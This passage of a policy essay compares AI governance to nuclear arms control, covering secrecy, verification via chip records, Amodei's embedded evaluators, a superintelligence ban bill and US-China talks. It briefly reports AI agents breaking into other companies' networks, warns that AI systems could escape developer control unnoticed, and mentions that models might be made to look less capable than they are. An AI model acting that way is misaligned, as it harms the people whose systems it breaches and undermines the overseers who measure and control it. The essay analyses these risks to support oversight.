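One argument against secrecy is that it limits what outsiders can learn about AI models. They can test a model that a company sells, but usually not one that it uses only internally. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the public knew almost nothing about it until the following March. To its credit, OpenAI spent much of that time on safety work, but nobody outside the company could require it to.

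In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warned in its report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies might use their best systems to automate AI research long before releasing them. A system could then escape its developers' control without anyone outside the company noticing, or a company could gain enormous power before a government knew there was anything to regulate. The report mainly described what could happen, but by 2026 companies were openly saying that AI did a growing share of their research.

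The incidents of 2026 showed that disclosure can also come late when something goes wrong. Hugging Face reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI had established that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other organisations came months after the first breach. Secrecy only partly explains these delays, since a company cannot disclose what it has not noticed, and some delay is reasonable while engineers close a security hole. But other developers were running similar agents in the meantime and could have benefited from an earlier warning.

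A developer can also cite real secrets to hide embarrassing facts. In 1948 a bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians who died sued the United States. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report on grounds of national security. In 1953 the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report, which let the government decide for itself whether the report was a military secret. When the report became public decades later, it described faults in the aircraft but nothing important about the equipment. In the roundtable Wellerstein calls the case "outright fraud", though a federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the government had not defrauded the court.

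Secrecy also lets each side imagine the worst about the other, as the United States did over the missile gap. But more information can increase the danger too, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team that learns it is narrowly behind has more reason to take risks. That result concerns information about a rival's capability, though, and a government can learn how carefully its rival tests an AI system without learning how close the rival is to winning.

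### Weights, methods and safety evidence

Much of the argument about secrecy goes wrong because people defend or attack secrecy in general, when the two sides are mostly talking about different information.

| | How it usually gets out | Main reason to protect it | Main reason to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Theft, or deliberate release | A thief can use the model at once, with its safeguards removed | Anyone can study the model, and no company controls it |
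| Research methods | Job changes, conversation, papers, clues from products | They help every competitor go faster | Open criticism improves research |
| Safety evidence (test results, incidents, known failures) | The developer publishes it, or a victim complains | Some details help attackers | Others can avoid the same failure or demand better safeguards |

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises are mainly concerned with the first two rows, and Apollo Research and other critics of closed development with the third. A company could guard its weights closely and still report within days that its agents had broken into someone's network. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a similar distinction when it promised to publish less in general but share more safety research. The Harrises also want legal protection for whistleblowers inside their secure project, so they do not think strong security requires silence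 about danger.

People who fear concentrated power may want companies to publish model weights, and separating what to share from what to keep secret will not resolve their disagreement with Aschenbrenner. Safety research can also improve a product, so a developer that shares it may make its rivals more competitive as well as more careful. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

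Safety evidence can be sensitive too. A full account of how an agent broke into a network could teach criminals to do the same, and a test showing that a model is dangerously good at hacking also reveals its abilities to rivals. In many cases a developer could publish what happened and how serious it was, and give the technical details only to those who need them to protect themselves. Someone else has to check that the developer is not using this exception to hide its mistakes, which is one argument for the embedded evaluators that Amodei has proposed.

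If governments impose military-grade security on AI laboratories, they will find it hard to loosen that security later. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted more openness, but the Soviet test and the exposure of Fuchs ended his efforts. In the roundtable, Wellerstein mentions AI among the fields where people now argue about secrecy, and warns that systems of secrecy "are easier to create than to un-create". Rules about what a laboratory must disclose would therefore be easier to set before its work becomes secret than afterwards.

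## What each view implies for governance

People who think AGI is inevitable usually want rules that steer it, or policies that help their own side get it first. People who see AI as a new Manhattan Project want the state to own it or to negotiate over it with rivals. If building AGI is a choice, the state can forbid it. Each of these policies needs further argument beyond the view it starts from.

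The belief that nobody can stop AI is hard to reconcile with wanting to steer it. A government that can make every developer test its models before release could also make them test for an extra year, so anyone who expects such rules to work has accepted that the state can slow AI, at least within its borders. The case for trying to win the race also depends on the further assumptions of the replaceability argument, and inevitability supports none of them. If AGI is coming anyway, a country that waits will still get the benefits, only later, unless a rival uses the delay to dominate it.

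Someone who accepts the bomb comparison could still favour private ownership of AI, since the United States lets private companies own nuclear power stations under licence. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something similar for AI. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would have the energy secretary, who is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Public ownership would end the race among American companies, but it could make the race with China worse.

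If building AGI is a choice, all governments together could prevent it, but one government can forbid it only where its own laws apply. The ability to ban AGI does not justify a ban, because permitting it is also a choice, and the case for a ban has to rest on the danger AGI poses.

### International control of the bomb

Scientists were planning for international control before anyone had tested a bomb. The Franck Report, which a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck finished in June 1945, proposed demonstrating the bomb to the new United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The committee thought secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, so lasting safety would require an agreement that countries could verify. Governments could either ration uranium ore so that nobody had enough for weapons, or allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium.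 The committee warned that under the second method, a country could legally stockpile purified material, then leave the agreement and quickly turn it into bombs.

In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group under David Lilienthal with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, while countries did safer work under licence. The group rejected a system in which countries ran their own plants and inspectors visited them. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons require much of the same work, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended, and rivals would compete to get as close to a bomb as the rules allowed. With an international authority, inspectors would have a much easier job, because any enrichment plant outside it would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was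 for.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishment for violators, which no country could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones, then work out the controls, with the veto intact. On December 31 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further.

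Each proposal required one side to trust the other first. Baruch's plan would have had the Soviet Union open its territory and stop its work on the bomb while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have had the United States destroy its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so a fairer plan might also have failed.

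Five countries had tested nuclear weapons by the time governments agreed on lasting controls. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised those five as nuclear powers. The other members promised not to build nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance by counting declared nuclear material and using seals and cameras. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month.

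Inspection under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is close to the system that Lilienthal's group rejected, and it has worked better than they feared. Its worst failures came where inspectors had no access. Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared sites, which inspectors found only after the 1991 war. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, much as the Franck committee had warned.

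### Chips in place of uranium

An AI treaty would need something that inspectors can count, and the usual candidate is the advanced chip.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | A few states | A few companies, which depend on one Dutch maker of the most advanced machines |
| Dangerous amount | About 25 kg, which stays the same | Falls as training becomes more efficient |
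| Ordinary uses | Few | Services for millions of customers |
| Useful life | Practically unlimited | A few years before newer chips outclass them |
| Result | A bomb, with fresh material for each one | A model that anyone with the file can copy |

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because they have a short useful life. A country can keep a stockpile of uranium forever, but it soon falls behind if it gets no new chips. The other differences mostly make control harder, especially the fall in the amount of computing power needed to reach a given AI capability.

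A treaty might require governments to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which President Biden required companies to report runs to the government in 2023. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a 100-day run of that size, using 40 per cent of the chips' capacity, would take about 29,000 chips. Including cooling, they would need about 40 megawatts, which is more power than 30,000 American homes use. A foreign intelligence service would have a good chance of noticing a run that large. But if training becomes 2.5 times as efficient every year, in two years an equally capable model would need only about 4,600 chips and between 6 and 7 megawatts. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch many more buildings.

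A limit on the size of training runs would also miss some of the work that now worries people most. An AI system that automates research might carry out thousands of small experiments without a very large run.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so checking compliance would require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) treats both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept.

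Suppose, for illustration, that instruments detect 21 suspicious tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 14 per cent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 33 per cent chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better than chance, but every extra visit would also give them another opportunity to spy.

Daley applies this to an agreement between the United States and China much milder than a ban. Each side would have to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, but could still carry them out. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint body would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for a visit when something looked wrong. This would give each country warning, so neither would have to fear a sudden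 leap by the other.

His main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. The more inspectors see, the more they learn about a rival's secrets. If they see less, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI would help inspectors catch cheating, but it would also help them work out secrets from the same records. Chips that could prove how their owner had used them, without revealing the training method, would reduce this problem, but they would not reveal undeclared chips.

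Daley assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises, and he accepts that this may be false. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn anyone. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence will give the winner a decisive advantage, an agreement becomes more urgent for the country behind and less attractive to the country ahead. The country ahead would need another reason to sign, such as the risk, raised by Katzke and Futerman, that the winner might lose control of superintelligence or provoke a war.

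### The July letter and Szilard's petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that Amodei signed. Simon Willison later recorded 1,324 signatures, and the signatories included Meta's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter describes this as "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and does not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

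Szilard's petition of July 1945 was far more specific. He wanted Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless Japan had refused detailed, published terms of surrender. Truman could have agreed to this on his own authority. But Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and General Groves's office held it until 1 August, when it went to the war secretary's office. Truman was still in Germany for the Potsdam conference, and the first bomb fell on 6 August.

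The signatories of 2026 had public attention, and Amodei also had a company he could slow down. Their letter did not name the conditions under which anyone should slow down, and signing it committed nobody to anything, but it can reasonably be defended. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as rivals who each lose by slowing down alone. Several of their leaders have said they would slow down together. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. In February, a month after his essay against a large slowdown, Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. Such offers mean little until someone can check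 who is complying, and the signatories were asking for the means to do that.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan is more concrete. In the first step, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of continuous access that its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic has committed to this step whatever its competitors do. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments. He does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

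The idea of embedded evaluators comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Those supervisors have legal powers, but a company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave. Even legal powers may not be enough. Federal Reserve supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but the Fed's own review concluded that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

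A limit on speed also requires a way to measure speed. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The second step needs measurements like this one, but a company close to the limit would have a motive to make its models look less capable than they were.

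The evaluators' reports might reassure other American companies, but Chinese officials would have much less reason to trust an American non-profit's word about an American company. An international agreement would therefore need evidence that both governments could check, such as the chip records in Daley's example.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced their bill on 23 September. Besides the permanent ban, it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks. That wording also covers AGI. If Brockman is right that the era of AGI has begun, the bill would outlaw a model OpenAI has already released.

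The penalties Sanders and Casar propose follow nuclear law only loosely. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes them as "on par" with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, and Sanders and Casar call their 20-year maximum prison sentence "similar". Twenty years is the maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme, but since 2004 federal law has set a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authorisation.

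The bill is also broader than the nuclear law because it would punish certain company decision-makers who break it recklessly. Unlike people who build a bomb, who know what they are building, AI developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it. If the law covered only people who knew they were creating a superintelligence, a developer could avoid prison by not looking closely at what its model might be able to do.

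The bill would also prohibit systems with any of six "precursor" traits, starting with the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the sponsors have said today's models can already automate research. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, in Tom's Guide, predicts that many existing chatbots would remain legal. Both could be right, because older chatbots may lack abilities the newest models have. But the bill would probably apply immediately to the companies' best systems, so its supporters need to defend it as an immediate halt as well as a precaution.

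The bill was still in committee in November. Several employees of AI companies support it, but the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. This narrower bill might be easier to pass but would be difficult to write, since Reason found that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it.

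An American ban would not bind China. Sanders and Casar would therefore commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and to using export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence.

### What governments have agreed so far

Current American policy is closer to the idea that AI is coming and that government should steer it lightly. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditors could do some of the work of Amodei's evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that feared falling behind could legally drop its promises.

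Four days earlier, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House had announced talks with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical but name the talks differently. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two countries are negotiating over AI far better than people at nearly everything.

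Before the talks continued in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control, and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump met Xi on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations.

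VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a more general Chinese account, in which the state news agency Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed more narrowly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that agreement in writing.

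The new understanding does not require either country to slow down or build less. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and three days before the meeting the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The closest precedent is again from 1963, when Washington and Moscow set up an emergency hotline. Like the AI incident channel, the hotline needed no inspections, which made it much easier to agree on than a complete test ban.

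### Whether China would accept a slowdown

Trump has not ruled out regulation. He told reporters after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", and he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. Given that belief, he will probably accept safety rules only if they slow the United States very little. His concern about lost value is reasonable, because a slowdown would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones.

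Harris and Harris are sceptical of a treaty with China because promises are hard to verify, and the arms-control negotiators they interviewed did not expect one either. Better verification would answer part of that objection.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei's proposal to slow down without giving up the American lead is such a deal. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling", presumably by holding back China's AI development, to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown.

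An example with invented numbers shows how the threat could work. Suppose China values winning at 10 and losing at 2, and thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of winning. Racing is then worth 4.4 to China, so it refuses a safe but permanent second place, which it values at 3. If the United States can reduce China's chance of winning to 10 per cent, racing is worth only 2.8, and China does better to accept second place.

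A threat like this works only if the United States would not carry it out once China agreed. Bessent and Amodei both want the chip controls in place anyway. If China will face the same controls whether or not it signs, they give it no reason to sign. China could also respond by building more of its own chips, which would weaken the threat every year. The alternative is to improve the offer. In the example, China would accept a deal worth 4.5 without any threat, perhaps one that shared the benefits of AI or let the lead pass from one country to the other under common safety rules.

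The nuclear record supports Goldstein and Salib's view of China. In 1963 the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a way for the existing nuclear powers to keep their monopoly. It tested its own bomb the following year and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. Most other countries accepted a permanently lower status, but many had a protector, and China has none today.

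Verification has a more encouraging history. In 1987, 24 years after the argument over three inspections or seven, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American inspectors then lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and monitored what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Few people in 1963 would have predicted this, and it became possible mainly because Mikhail Gorbachev wanted an agreement enough to let the inspectors in.
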